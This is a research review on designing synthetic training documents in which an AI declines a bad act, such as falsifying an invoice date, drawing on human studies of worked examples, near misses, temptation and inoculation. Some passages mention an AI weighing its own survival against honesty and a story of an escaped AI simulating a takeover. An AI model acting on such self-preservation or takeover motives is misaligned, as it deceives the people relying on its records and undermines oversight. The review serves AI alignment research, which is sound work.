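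In a typical study of this kind, Namy, Gentner and Clepper taught four-year-olds the made-up word "blicket". Children who saw both a baseball cap and a fedora called blickets were more likely to extend the word to a sombrero than to an igloo of similar shape and colour. Children who saw only one of the hats remained unsure. Seeing a second hat helped children learn that a blicket was something to wear, but couldn't teach them the limits of the category, such as whether it included hoods.

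The meta-analysis includes at least one contrast between a right case and a wrong one. Richland and McDonough (2010) had students compare a proper use of proportional reasoning with an improper one and found an effect of 0.54, close to the meta-analysis's average of 0.50, with a wide confidence interval (0.06 to 1.01). Research on incorrect worked solutions offers much more evidence on such contrasts. Gick and Paterson's study is not in the sample. The average is therefore good evidence that comparison helps people learn what examples share, but weak evidence about the value of showing a rejected alternative.

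Alfieri and colleagues suggest that teachers who want students to distinguish two categories should begin with what the categories have in common. A biology class might first ask why a cactus and yeast belong to the same broad group of organisms, then ask what makes one a plant and the other a fungus. This fits with structural alignment, in which people have to match the parts of two cases before the important differences stand out. The honest and dishonest acts in Example A have similar common ground because both start from the same late invoice.

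### When does comparison help?

People benefit most when they can see the cases together. Zheng and Gentner (2026) showed five- and six-year-olds four pictures of a farmer's carrot gardens. Two had brown soil and healthy carrots. The other two had red soil and sick carrots. One of these also had a broken sprinkler, and the other had a tree that blocked the sun. A child could blame the red soil for both failures, or blame the sprinkler for one and the shade for the other.

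All the children saw the gardens one at a time and tried to explain why some carrots were sick. The experimenter then showed the pictures again to check their memory, and either left each one on the table or took it away. Finally, the children predicted what would grow in four new gardens, with the same soils and objects paired differently. Those who could still see the original pictures based an average of 3.4 of their 4 predictions on soil, compared with 1.2 for those who couldn't, a very large effect (*d* = 1.67). Poor memory is unlikely to explain the difference, because nearly all the children in both groups could say which gardens had grown sick carrots.

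Choice-point documents meet this condition in one respect, because the bad action and the refusal appear in the same text. If stories about good AIs and stories about bad ones were in separate documents, the reader would have to connect them, and it is unclear whether a language model compares documents at all.

Learners also need a reason to compare. In a second experiment, Zheng and Gentner found that four-year-olds were much more likely to settle on the soil when the experimenter grouped the gardens by outcome and asked what was alike about each pair (*d* = 1.08). These children also saw all the gardens at once, which may explain part of the difference. Asking learners to explain may work better than asking them to compare. In a third experiment with older children, 19 of the 26 who first tried to explain why some carrots were sick predicted by soil every time. Only 8 of the 26 who could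 see the gardens but weren't asked for an explanation at the start did so. Zheng and Gentner also cite a study of adults sorting robots into two categories, in which those who had to explain why a robot belonged to its category reported making more comparisons than those told to compare.

In the meta-analysis, general requests to compare worked about as well as questions that directed learners to particular features. But Roelle and Berthold warn, in *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, that when the material is complex, just asking learners to compare may not be enough for them to find the relevant similarities and differences. Similarly, a long story about an AI, with many characters and events, could make its one important choice hard to notice.

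The evidence on when to state the principle is weaker than it appears in the table. All 29 tests behind the figure of 1.18 come from Schwartz and Bransford's three experiments, in which the explanation always followed the cases. Those experiments do show that college students needed both the cases and an explanation to understand memory research. But the children in the museum learned to use a brace even though the experimenter never explained how it worked. Schwartz and colleagues' inventors also did better than the other students on a question about pressure before anyone had taught them the formula, using ratios in 35% of their answers, compared with 14% for the students who already had the formula and had heard a lecture on ratios.

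A later explanation may therefore matter most when learners can see a difference but can't work out its significance themselves. It may also help the lesson last. The benefit of comparison generally shrank by more than half when the test came on a later day, but there was no such decline when learners had been told the principle before the test.

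## When do worked examples help, and do worked mistakes add anything?

Example A puts an honest act beside a dishonest one and lays out the steps of the choice, as a worked example does in a textbook. Beginners learn mathematics well from solutions like this. Showing mistakes adds little on average in school subjects, though it made a large difference in one experiment on social skills.

### Studying solutions instead of finding them

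John Sweller and Graham Cooper made the case for worked examples in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). Their students learned to rearrange equations, such as isolating *a* in (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *d*. Some solved one problem after another, while others studied a solved problem (*a* + *b* = *cd*, so *a* = *cd* − *b*) and then tried a similar one. The second group spent less time learning. They also solved test problems faster and with fewer errors, but only if those problems had the same structure as the ones they had studied.

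The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. A beginner who has to isolate *a* compares the equation with the goal, looks for a move that would bring the two closer, and keeps track of what is left to do. Likourezos and Kalyuga describe the heavy load this kind of search puts on inexperienced problem solvers' working memory. The search leaves little capacity for learning to recognize the type of problem and the moves that suit it. A worked example removes the search, so the student can focus on the moves.

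In *The worked-example effect*, Schwonke, Renkl and colleagues tested whether worked examples look good only when compared with unaided problem solving, as some critics suspected. They added examples to a Cognitive Tutor, a program that supports students as they solve problems. In the first of two experiments, students with the examples reached a similar level of skill in less time than students who used the standard program.

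*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 181 results from 55 studies of learners from primary school to university. The average effect was 0.48 on Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same measure as Cohen's *d*. This is about as large as the average effect of comparing cases. Worked examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it.

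Individual results vary widely around the average. Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues (2022), the same four researchers, presented an earlier version of the analysis under the same title. Its individual results ranged from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 of the 185 were negative. Chance could account for only about 6% of that variation.

This evidence is a limited guide to writing synthetic documents, because most of these experiments compared studying solutions with solving problems, whereas a developer is choosing between two kinds of text. Example B doesn't show how the system decided to report the misplaced delivery charge, so a reader who wanted the method would have to reconstruct it, which is somewhat like solving the problem unaided. The steps in example A would therefore plausibly help, but a fairer test would compare full solutions with bare answers.

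### When solved problems stop helping

Worked examples lose their advantage as learners gain experience, and can become a hindrance. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues demonstrated it in *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), with trade apprentices learning about relay circuits. The apprentices did better with worked examples at first, but after more training they did better by solving problems themselves.

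The explanation again involves working memory. An experienced learner knows the solution as a single familiar pattern. Printed steps add work because the learner has to read them and match them to a method they can already use without help.

The pattern is less consistent in mathematics as a whole. In *Worked Examples*, a summary of the 2023 meta-analysis, Adler reports that some studies found a larger benefit for students who knew less, some for students who knew more, and others no difference.

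If the reversal applied to conduct, the value of a worked refusal would depend on how hard the choice was. Most people already know that a bookkeeper shouldn't falsify an arrival date, so they would learn little from seeing the reasoning. They might learn more from a case where the right act is less obvious, such as deciding whether to correct a colleague's mistyped date without asking.

### Explaining the steps

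Students can learn very different things from the same worked example. In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Michelene Chi and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they studied solved mechanics problems. The students who later solved the most problems had said more about why each step followed and which principle it relied on. They had also noticed more often when they didn't understand something. The weaker students tended to restate the steps and believe they had understood them.

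The study compared only a handful of students and couldn't show that explaining caused the better results, since able students may explain more. Renkl (1999) later supported the general idea in *Learning mathematics from worked-out examples*, concluding that only learners who process examples actively gain much from them.

Asking students to explain the steps in a worked example doesn't reliably help. In the studies that Barbieri and colleagues combined, worked examples had a smaller effect when they came with prompts to explain a step, such as why someone multiplied two probabilities. Answering takes time and attention, and a student who can't answer may gain nothing from trying. But the comparison is between different studies, which differed in many ways besides the prompts, so it is weak evidence that explaining is harmful.

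What learners explain may matter more than whether someone asks them to explain. This is clearest outside mathematics. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, points out that most people associate worked examples with mathematics and physics, where a fixed procedure leads to the answer. In subjects without one, an example usually contains both a skill to learn and a topic used to illustrate it. A written debate about stem cells, for instance, can teach how to argue, but a reader may learn only about stem cells. When Silke Schworm and Renkl tested this in 2007 with examples of good argumentation, prompts about the structure of the arguments improved students' own arguing, but prompts about the topic did not.

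Example A has the same two layers. It is about invoices, but it is meant to teach honesty towards someone who relies on the records. A reader might learn only not to edit arrival dates.

### Mistakes on the page

An incorrect worked example shows a typical mistake and labels it as one. A child who thinks of decimals as whole numbers may say that 0.25 is larger than 0.7, because 25 is larger than 7. The textbook presents this answer as an imaginary pupil's, and students explain what went wrong.

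Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl tested worked mistakes with probability problems in *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (2007). In their first experiment, some learners saw only correct solutions, some saw correct and incorrect ones, and some saw the same mixture with the errors highlighted. Half of each group also had to write explanations. On problems that differed substantially from the examples, learners with good prior knowledge did better after the mixture, while those with poor prior knowledge did better after correct solutions alone. Highlighting the errors helped only the learners with poor prior knowledge.

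A second experiment found the same dependence on prior knowledge and suggested a reason. When learners were shown errors, they produced some useful new kinds of explanation but explained the underlying principles much less often. That is a problem only for beginners, who don't yet know the principles.

The opposite prediction is also reasonable. Adler suggests that incorrect examples may be most useful to students who know little, because they are the ones likely to make the mistake. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) assigned 74 fourth and fifth graders, aged about 9 to 11, who were learning about decimals, to compare either a correct solution with an incorrect one or two correct solutions (published as a journal article by Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson in 2012). Pupils who saw mistakes learned the correct procedures better and remembered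 more of the key ideas. They also talked more about correct concepts, such as how large a decimal is, so the mistakes seem to have drawn their attention to those concepts.

Every pupil in this experiment compared two solutions, and only the correctness of one of them varied, so it made the comparison that the museum experiment on skyscrapers lacked. A larger experiment did not reproduce the result. In Durkin's doctoral dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, 342 pupils of the same ages worked in pairs for about two hours. One group compared correct and incorrect examples side by side, another studied both kinds one after another, and a third studied only correct ones. The groups did not differ overall in their grasp of concepts, skill with procedures or number of remaining misconceptions. Among pupils who had few misconceptions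 at the start, those who saw the two kinds side by side did worse on procedures than those who saw them in sequence. Durkin suggests that the comparison may have overwhelmed some pupils, and calls for tests with more guidance.

The benefit of studying mistakes may also take time to appear. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2012), 208 middle-school students either found, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors or solved the same problems with feedback. The two groups scored about the same on an immediate test, but a week later the students who had worked on errors scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher. Since neither group studied only correct examples, the experiment doesn't show that errors teach better than correct examples.

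*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) gives the broadest estimate. It combines 177 results from 42 papers that compared incorrect examples with correct examples or with problem solving. The average effect was 0.136 standard deviations in favour of the incorrect examples. At that size, the average student who studied incorrect examples would outscore about 55% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

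Barbieri and colleagues found that studies using correct examples alone had larger effects than studies using incorrect examples, whether alone or mixed with correct ones. This counts against the idea that adding mistakes to correct examples generally improves them, but it doesn't contradict the small positive average, since both kinds of example can beat ordinary practice. However, only 7 of the 40 articles in the 2022 version used incorrect examples, so differences in topic or age group could easily affect the comparison.

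The two meta-analyses' results also seem to conflict on whether explanation helps. Worked examples in general had smaller effects when students were prompted to explain, but Alemdag and colleagues found that incorrect examples worked better when either the students or the teacher explained the error. This may be because a student can copy a correct solution without understanding it and still get the next answer right, while a wrong solution is useful only to someone who knows what is wrong with it.

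### Good and bad models in social skills training

Training in social skills is closer to conduct than algebra is, and companies have used it since the 1970s under the name *behaviour modelling*. Trainees watch someone handle a situation such as a complaint, usually on video, then practise it and receive feedback. The person they watch almost always handles it well. Trainers have worried that people would copy a bad example, or at least learn less from one.

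Baldwin tested this in *Effects of Stimulus Variability on Trainee Outcomes* (1988; journal article 1992) with 72 management undergraduates who were learning to be assertive without being aggressive. In one video, a man gets a car dealer to fix a bad brake repair. In another, he refuses to lend a friend his car. Each scene also had a bad version, in which the same man handled the situation badly and got a worse result. Every trainee first received a list of six principles, then watched four showings and noted which behaviours matched the list.

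Baldwin assigned trainees at random to one of four programmes. The groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of the training or their scores on a written test of the principles. Baldwin also tested their behaviour in three ways. Straight after the session, they acted out the car repair scene as they had seen it, which tested *reproduction*. Four weeks later, they acted out a new situation, which tested *generalisation*. The third test was secret. An experimenter told the trainees that the study was over and sent them down the hall to meet a friend, who tried hard to sell them a set of three business publications for $72.50. Raters who didn't know which videos each trainee had seen used a recording to score how assertively the trainee resisted. This test measured what Baldwin called *transfer*, the use of the skill outside the training setting.

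| Videos shown | Reproduction | Generalisation in a role-play | Transfer to the sales pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good repair scene, four times | Highest | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Good repair scene and good lending scene, twice each | Next highest | No reliable difference | Lower |
| Good and bad repair scenes, twice each | Lower | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Good and bad versions of both scenes, once each | Lower | No reliable difference | Higher |

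Trainees who saw bad models scored much lower on reproduction and much higher on transfer than those who didn't. Whether trainees saw bad models accounted for 25% of the variation in reproduction scores and 23% in transfer scores. The transfer difference was roughly one standard deviation, about seven times the average effect of incorrect examples in the 2025 meta-analysis.

The middle two rows are the most informative because both groups saw the good repair scene twice. In their other two showings, one group watched a different good scene and the other watched a near miss, the repair scene handled badly. The near-miss group copied the original scene less well but handled the salesman better. Adding a second good scene had no detectable effect on transfer compared with repeating the first. This is the clearest human evidence so far that a near miss can teach something that another good example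 doesn't.

This was one experiment with 18 people in each group, and Baldwin treated the comparisons between particular groups as exploratory because making so many raises the risk of a chance finding. It is also puzzling that the bad models made a difference only to the sales pitch, since the role-play took place in the same visit and was also a new situation. Perhaps seeing a skill go wrong helps people notice when they need it, which matters less in a role-play, where everyone knows what the exercise is for. If so, the secret sales-pitch test comes closer to measuring a disposition. But the difference could also come from the particular scenes, or from chance.

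Earlier work at the training company Zenger-Miller did not show such a large benefit. In *When Wrong is Alright* (1987), Darlene Russ-Eft and Linda Zucchelli describe a study of 20 adults who watched either two good models or a bad one followed by a good one. The two groups differed little in recall or role-play performance, either immediately or a week later. This agrees with Baldwin's role-play result, though the study included no secret test. In related academic studies, people who saw two bad models and no good one could neither recall the key behaviours nor perform them. Russ-Eft and Zucchelli recommend showing the bad model first, partly because a bad model shown after a good one added little to what people recalled.

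Taylor, Russ-Eft and Chan later combined 117 studies in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Behavior Modeling Training* (2005). Training affected what people learned more than how they behaved at work. Behaviour at work improved most in programmes that showed both good and bad models. It also improved more when trainees made up their own practice scenarios, when their managers were trained too, and when the workplace rewarded the new behaviour. As with the mathematics studies, the programmes that used bad models may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result is in the same direction as Baldwin's, and it concerns ordinary jobs.

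### A refusal is not a mistake

None of this evidence bears directly on choice-point documents, because an AI that declines a bad action hasn't made a mistake. A *worked refusal* shows the steps from noticing the bad option to rejecting it, while a *worked mistake* shows somebody taking it. Example A is a worked refusal. It would be a worked mistake if the system changed the 11th to the 12th and the manager then ordered parts based on the false record.

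Sweller and Cooper's experiments support the step-by-step form of a worked refusal, as do most of the studies in the 2023 meta-analysis. They provide no evidence for naming the rejected option, because a correct algebra solution normally leaves out the wrong moves, as example B does.

Baldwin's study and the studies of incorrect examples support worked mistakes only when they are combined with good examples. The closest equivalent in training data would be pairs of documents in which one AI falsifies the date and another leaves it alone. Baldwin's good videos don't show someone declining an available bad action. In one of them a man refuses to lend his car, but he is turning down a request, and the set-up doesn't have him consider the meek response and decide against it.

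*Refutation texts* are closer to a worked refusal because they state a common misconception, immediately say that it is false, and explain what is true. For example, a text might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun, then say that this is wrong and that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. In *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (2022), Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons with other ways of learning the same material and found an average effect of 0.41. That is encouraging for the format, but these texts correct false beliefs about the world, and a person who falsifies a record usually has no false belief to correct.

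A version of Baldwin's experiment could test whether learners need to see the mistake carried out or only hear it named and rejected. One group would watch the man get his brakes repaired, and a second would also watch him fail. A third would watch him succeed after saying aloud that he was tempted to let the matter drop and why he wouldn't. If the third group resisted the salesman as well as the second, hearing the bad option named and rejected would be enough.

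A worked refusal might not be enough, because the bad act never happens and readers can't see its results. Baldwin's trainees saw the bad approach fail, so they could judge it by what happened. In a refusal, the text has to explain what would have gone wrong, as the system does in example A when it tells the manager that a false date would mislead, and readers have to believe that explanation.

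## What do people learn from watching someone resist temptation?

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tested whether people learn anything just from seeing restraint. They showed children a person obeying or breaking a rule, then left each child alone with a similar temptation. Watching someone obey helped children resist, but this was harder to demonstrate than the harm from watching someone disobey.

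### Forbidden toys

In 1964, Walters and Parke showed boys a film in which a mother tells her child not to play with some toys and leaves the room, and the child plays with them anyway. The film had three endings: the mother came back and rewarded the child, came back and punished the child, or stayed away. A fourth group saw no film. Each boy then spent time alone with toys he had been told not to touch.

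Boys who had seen the child rewarded gave in more readily than boys who had seen no film. Even those who had seen the child punished gave in somewhat more readily. Walters and Parke suggest that the ending only signalled whether such behaviour was allowed in that setting. If so, boys in all three film groups got the idea of playing with forbidden toys, and seeing the punishment held some of them back.

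None of these films showed a child who obeyed, but Aletha Stein's *Imitation of Resistance to Temptation* (1967) included such a model. Children who had watched someone give in were more likely to give in themselves, but those who had watched someone resist were no better at resisting than children who had seen no model. Lawrence Rosenkoetter tested both kinds of model again in 1973. In 1977, Kay Bussey and David Perry published an experiment on imitating resistance, subtitled *Conclusive Evidence for an Elusive Effect*.

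A model who resists temptation may have less effect than one who gives in, partly because many children would follow the rule anyway. If three children in ten break a rule without having seen any model, a resisting model can improve the behaviour of at most three, while a rule-breaking model can worsen the behaviour of seven. Restraint is also hard to recognise, because a child who sits beside a toy without touching it might be obeying a rule or might just find the toy dull.

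In *The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability* (1978), Ignatius Toner, Ross Parke and Steven Yussen studied resistance to temptation in 90 boys of preschool and early primary age. Boys who watched televised children resist attractive but forbidden toys broke the rule less than boys who saw no model, both immediately and a week later. The room offered the boys no other activity, so they weren't just copying something else the model did.

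A spoken reason seems to strengthen the effect. In *Learning Resistance to Temptation Through Observation* (1979), Joan Grusec and colleagues found that an obedient model influenced children more when the model said there was a rule and gave a reason for keeping it. The explanation makes clear that the model didn't avoid the toy just because it was dull, and it gives the child something to repeat when alone.

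These experiments support the basic idea behind choice-point documents, but they compare watching someone resist temptation with watching no one. To test the stronger claim that such demonstrations teach better than generic virtue, the experiments would need another group that watches a kind, cheerful child in a room without forbidden toys.

### Stories about telling the truth

Synthetic documents are closer to stories than to live demonstrations. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested three famous stories on 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child had to identify toys by their sounds, but the last toy came with unrelated music. The experimenter told the child not to peek and left the room for a minute, and 198 children peeked. She then came back, read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

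In "Pinocchio" and "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the main character lies and suffers for it. Neither story reliably reduced lying compared with "The Tortoise and the Hare". In the legend of the cherry tree, George Washington admits to his father that he cut down the tree and is praised for his honesty. About half of the children who had peeked confessed after hearing this story, compared with around 30% after "The Tortoise and the Hare".

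In the George Washington story, George has already done wrong, but he tells the truth when he could have lied. The other two stories show characters making mistakes, without an example of someone choosing well. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues rewrote the George Washington story so that George lies, his father finds out, and George loses his axe. This version had no detectable effect.

This result has several limitations. The children heard the story after they had peeked, so the experiment measured confession and couldn't show whether a story helps anyone resist temptation. The experimenter also asked children who heard the original legend to be like George Washington, and asked those who heard the stories about liars not to be like the main character. The rewritten legend changed both what George did and what happened to him, so either change could explain why it failed.

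Later results are mixed. *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (Sai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Romanian study in which neither kind of story helped, and one from Singapore in which a positive story helped children aged three and four but not those aged five and six. Its own first experiment used Chinese stories with 108 children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked.

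| Story | Children who confessed |
|---|---|
| Guo Moruo admits to picking flowers, and his uncle praises him | 13 of 36 |
| Sima Guang lies about peeling walnuts, and his father punishes him | 5 of 36 |
| Zu Ti gets up early every day to practise with his sword | 3 of 36 |

Sai and colleagues did not ask the children to imitate anyone, so a request to imitate is not essential. They chose the Zu Ti story as a control because it has nothing to do with honesty, but it does show a person of good character who faces no temptation. It is the closest example in these studies to a diffuse portrayal, and the children who heard it confessed least. The comparison is still unfair to diffuse portrayals, because Zu Ti's virtue is diligence rather than honesty. A better control would be a story about an honest boy who has nothing to gain by lying.

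*The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour* (Liang, Wang and Zhou, 2025) reports a larger effect among Chinese children aged 7 to 11. After the George Washington story, 79% were honest, compared with 43% of the control group. But the researchers counted children who never peeked as honest, although the story came too late to affect peeking. They also report 28% honesty in the control group in a second comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

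Praise may explain much of the effect of all these stories. Liang and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that the George Washington story works because it shows honesty being rewarded. A child could learn from it that adults are pleased when you own up, which is useful but isn't the same as learning to care about the truth. In example A, the bookkeeping system gets no praise and may lose its place. A refusal that requires a sacrifice is better evidence of good character, but stories in which honesty is rewarded may be better at getting people to imitate it.

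### A weak attack and its refutation

Research on persuasion has compared naming the wrong option with only praising the right one, which the toy experiments did not do. In 1961, William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis studied beliefs that almost everyone holds and nobody disputes, such as that it is good to brush your teeth often. They thought such beliefs would be easy to undermine because people have had no practice defending them. By analogy with vaccines, they proposed *inoculation*, in which people are shown a few weak arguments against a belief along with replies to them.

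Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities. They used two beliefs, that antibiotics have been very important to mankind and that investing in education is very important. One group read essays that raised objections to the beliefs and refuted them. Another read essays of the same length that gave only supporting arguments, and a third read nothing. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on each belief. The students rated their agreement with each belief on a 15-point scale before and after the attack.

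| What students read first | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections and refutations | 12.9 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.4 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| Nothing | 13.1 | 10.9 | 2.2 |

Students who had read only supporting arguments started with the strongest belief but ended up almost level with those who had read nothing. A test given right after the essays would have wrongly favored supporting arguments as the better method. If choice-point documents resemble inoculation and diffuse portrayals resemble supportive essays, the difference might appear only under pressure.

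The result was less consistent when each belief was analyzed separately. On education, inoculation did better than both alternatives. On antibiotics, it did better than the supportive essay but not reliably better than no treatment. Fransen and colleagues point out that they used the original antibiotics texts, which are over 60 years old and may no longer convince readers.

A 2010 meta-analysis by John Banas and Stephen Rains found that inoculation beat no treatment by about 0.4 standard deviations and supportive arguments by about 0.2. The 0.2 figure is the relevant one for comparing two kinds of text, and it is well below what Fransen and colleagues found. Only about half of the studies in the meta-analysis included a group that received supportive arguments.

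Supportive arguments may still help when combined with refutations. McGuire (1961) reasoned that refuting an objection protects people against that objection directly, but protects them against new ones mainly by prompting them to look for reasons to hold their belief. Supportive arguments supply those reasons. He therefore predicted that the combination would protect people more if the refutation came first, because they would then have a motive to pay attention to the support. A developer could test this ordering by putting choice-point documents before diffuse portrayals.

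But inoculation protects beliefs, and a person can believe firmly in honesty and still falsify a record. It also prepares people for other people's arguments, and nobody is trying to persuade the system in example A.

### When warnings backfire

DARE, an American school drug education programme, tried to inoculate children against peer pressure by teaching them facts about drugs and how to refuse them. A 1994 meta-analysis by Susan Ennett and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on drug use.

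Refusal training might do harm by suggesting that offers of drink and drugs are common. A pupil who practises refusing alcohol for several lessons could reasonably conclude that most people their age drink. William Hansen and John Graham compared refusal training with lessons that corrected exaggerated ideas of how many teenagers drink, smoke and use drugs. They reported in 1991 that the corrective lessons reduced use, while refusal training did not. In *Resistance-skills training and onset of alcohol use* (1995), Donaldson, Graham and colleagues reported evidence of both beneficial and potentially harmful effects of refusal training in public and private Catholic schools.

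A field experiment in Arizona shows how a warning can spread the behaviour it condemns. Visitors to the Petrified Forest National Park often take pieces of fossilised wood home. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) put up different signs and measured theft. When a sign said that many past visitors had taken wood (a *descriptive norm*, or what people do), visitors stole nearly 8% of the marked pieces. When a sign asked people not to take any (an *injunctive norm*, or what people disapprove of), they stole under 2%.

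Both signs named the forbidden act, so naming it can't explain the difference. The harmful message was that many people do it. A story can make a bad action available without suggesting that it is common. Example A does this reasonably well, since it mentions that the system can edit dates but not that other systems do. A story in which the system reflects that every other bookkeeping program adjusts its figures would be riskier, even if the system then refused. A reader who meets thousands of stories about AIs tempted to commit fraud might also conclude that AIs usually want to.

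Many children's television programmes show characters being unkind for most of an episode before they make up at the end, and young viewers may not connect the ending to the earlier unkindness. In *Be Kind to Three-Legged Dogs* (2008), Marie-Louise Mares and Emily Acosta studied a cartoon in which dogs learn to accept a dog with three legs. Many young viewers thought the lesson was about three-legged dogs rather than about accepting people who are different. Mares and Michael Braun extended this research to sitcoms for older children in 2013, studying how conflict between characters affects viewers' moral reasoning about excluding others.

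A story that spends nine pages on a scheme to falsify accounts and one paragraph on abandoning it carries a similar risk, whatever its author intended.

### Should the model struggle?

A writer who shows a refusal also has to decide how difficult the refusal should be. Researchers who study teaching distinguish *mastery models*, who perform well from the start, from *coping models*, who begin with difficulty and doubt and gradually improve.

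Dale Schunk and Antoinette Hanson compared mastery and coping models in *Peer Models* (1985), with children aged 8 to 10 who had trouble with subtraction. Some watched a video of a mastery model, a child who solved every problem with confidence. Others watched a coping model, a child who made mistakes, said that the work was hard, and slowly got better. Both groups learned more than children who watched a teacher, and children who saw no model learned the least. But the coping model was no better than the mastery model.

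In a 1987 follow-up with fractions, Schunk, Hanson and Paula Cox did find that a single coping model helped children more than a single mastery model. However, several mastery models worked as well as a coping model. One explanation is that children learn most from someone they consider similar to themselves. A pupil who finds fractions hard sees a struggling child as similar, and a pupil who watches several confident children is more likely to find one who seems similar in some other way.

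The same pattern holds for fear. Donald Meichenbaum found in 1971 that people afraid of snakes benefited more from watching models who were visibly afraid at first and talked themselves through it than from watching models who stayed calm.

This suggests showing temptation to an audience that feels it. Someone who often wants to falsify records may need to see how a person with the same wish resists it, while someone who has never wanted to won't recognise the model's struggle. But the coping models in these studies struggle with a lack of skill or confidence, which no one holds against a child learning fractions. People would think worse of a bookkeeper who struggled not to commit fraud.

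There is also evidence that adults behave better when they think about a temptation beforehand. PsyPost's *Anticipating temptation may reduce unethical behavior, research finds* describes an experiment in which a coin flip decided how much work people had to do, and they reported the result themselves. Those who were encouraged to anticipate temptation, and who saw their conduct as consistent with their future selves, reported results in line with chance. The others were more likely to lie to get less work. In a second experiment, 161 people judged unethical acts in six workplace scenarios. They supported such acts less if they had anticipated temptation and considered all six scenarios together, perhaps because a small lapse is harder to excuse when it is plainly part of a series.

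People in both experiments recognised in advance that they might be tempted themselves, rather than watching a model who was tempted. A model can calmly do the same. The system in example A notices that it could change the date and sees what that would achieve, but nothing in the story suggests that it has to fight an urge.

### Self-control and virtue

Aristotle thought the difference between resisting an urge and not having one was a difference in character. In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he separates the virtuous person from the self-controlled one, and both from people who act badly. Applied to a human bookkeeper with a late invoice, the distinctions look like this:

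| Character | Wants to change the date | Believes it would be wrong | Changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | No | Yes | No |
| Self-controlled | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak-willed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vicious | Yes | No | Yes |

The virtuous and the self-controlled bookkeeper leave identical records. Aristotle ranks the virtuous one higher because that person's desires agree with their judgment. This matters in practice too, because the self-controlled bookkeeper differs from the weak-willed one only in winning the struggle against temptation, and might lose it when tired or when more is at stake.

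John McDowell developed the idea in two papers, *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) and *Virtue and Reason* (1979). On a common view of moral choice, a good person weighs the advantages of a bad act against the reasons not to do it and finds those reasons stronger. McDowell thinks this describes the self-controlled person. In his view, when a virtuous person sees clearly what a situation requires, the advantages of acting otherwise are *silenced* rather than outweighed, meaning they don't count as reasons at all.

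If McDowell is right, a story in which an AI weighs its survival against the manager's trust shows the wrong kind of mind, even if the AI reaches the right answer, because the same weighing could lead to the wrong answer in the next story. His account seems to favour diffuse portrayals of virtue, in which the characters never consider fraud.

But even with silencing, a virtuous bookkeeper can know that the date is editable and that changing it would save their job. They just don't treat this as a reason to change it. Doing right can also be painful. Aristotle says of courage that a good person faces death with more pain than others, because their life is more worth living. Some philosophers think this counts against McDowell, since a loss that hurts still seems to have some weight. A defender can answer that the brave person regrets the loss but doesn't count it as a reason to run away.

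In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), Philippa Foot asks whether an act shows more virtue when it is hard or when it is easy, and answers that it depends on where the difficulty comes from. Poverty makes returning a lost purse harder and more admirable, but if someone finds it hard because they are inclined to steal, the difficulty shows that their honesty is incomplete.

By this standard, the pressure in a choice-point document should come from the situation. In Example A, it comes from a missed target, an unchecked record and a product that the firm may replace. In Tice and colleagues' story of the escaped AI that keeps simulating a takeover, much of the pressure comes from the AI's own desire to take over, although both AIs decline to act badly.

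Evidence on coping models suggests that learners who already feel a temptation may need to see someone overcome it. A human learner can copy that person's method of coping without acquiring their urges. But if training a language model selects a whole character for it to play, as Marks and colleagues describe, the language model might acquire the character's urges too.

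## Which of these human findings should carry over to language models?

Psychologists explain the human results through limited memory, comparison, explanation and imitation. A language model learns from a synthetic document only by learning to predict every sentence in it, whether the sentence describes a good act or a bad one. Only some of the human mechanisms have a counterpart in this process.

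### Steps, reasons and prior knowledge

Limited working memory has no obvious counterpart in language models. Worked examples spare beginners the search for a solution, but a model in training isn't searching for one. That benefit may therefore not carry over to models, and the expertise reversal effect may not either.

Written steps could still help for a different reason. Training on a text makes similar text more likely, so a model trained on worked refusals may write out similar reasoning before it acts. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), a paper on training small models to grade answers, cites a finding that fine-tuning without written reasoning makes reasoning models worse.

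Nobody can ask a model to explain a document to itself during this kind of training, but the writer can include the explanation in the text. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared models that learned new information through fine-tuning with models that were given it in the prompt. The fine-tuned models sometimes generalised surprisingly narrowly, and models could do better when the information was in the prompt. Fine-tuning generalised better when its data also included inferences that a model had drawn from information in its prompt. The reasons in example A may work similarly, by stating a conclusion that the model wouldn't otherwise draw in training. But these experiments only tested knowledge and inference, so they don't show whether the same method would work for conduct.

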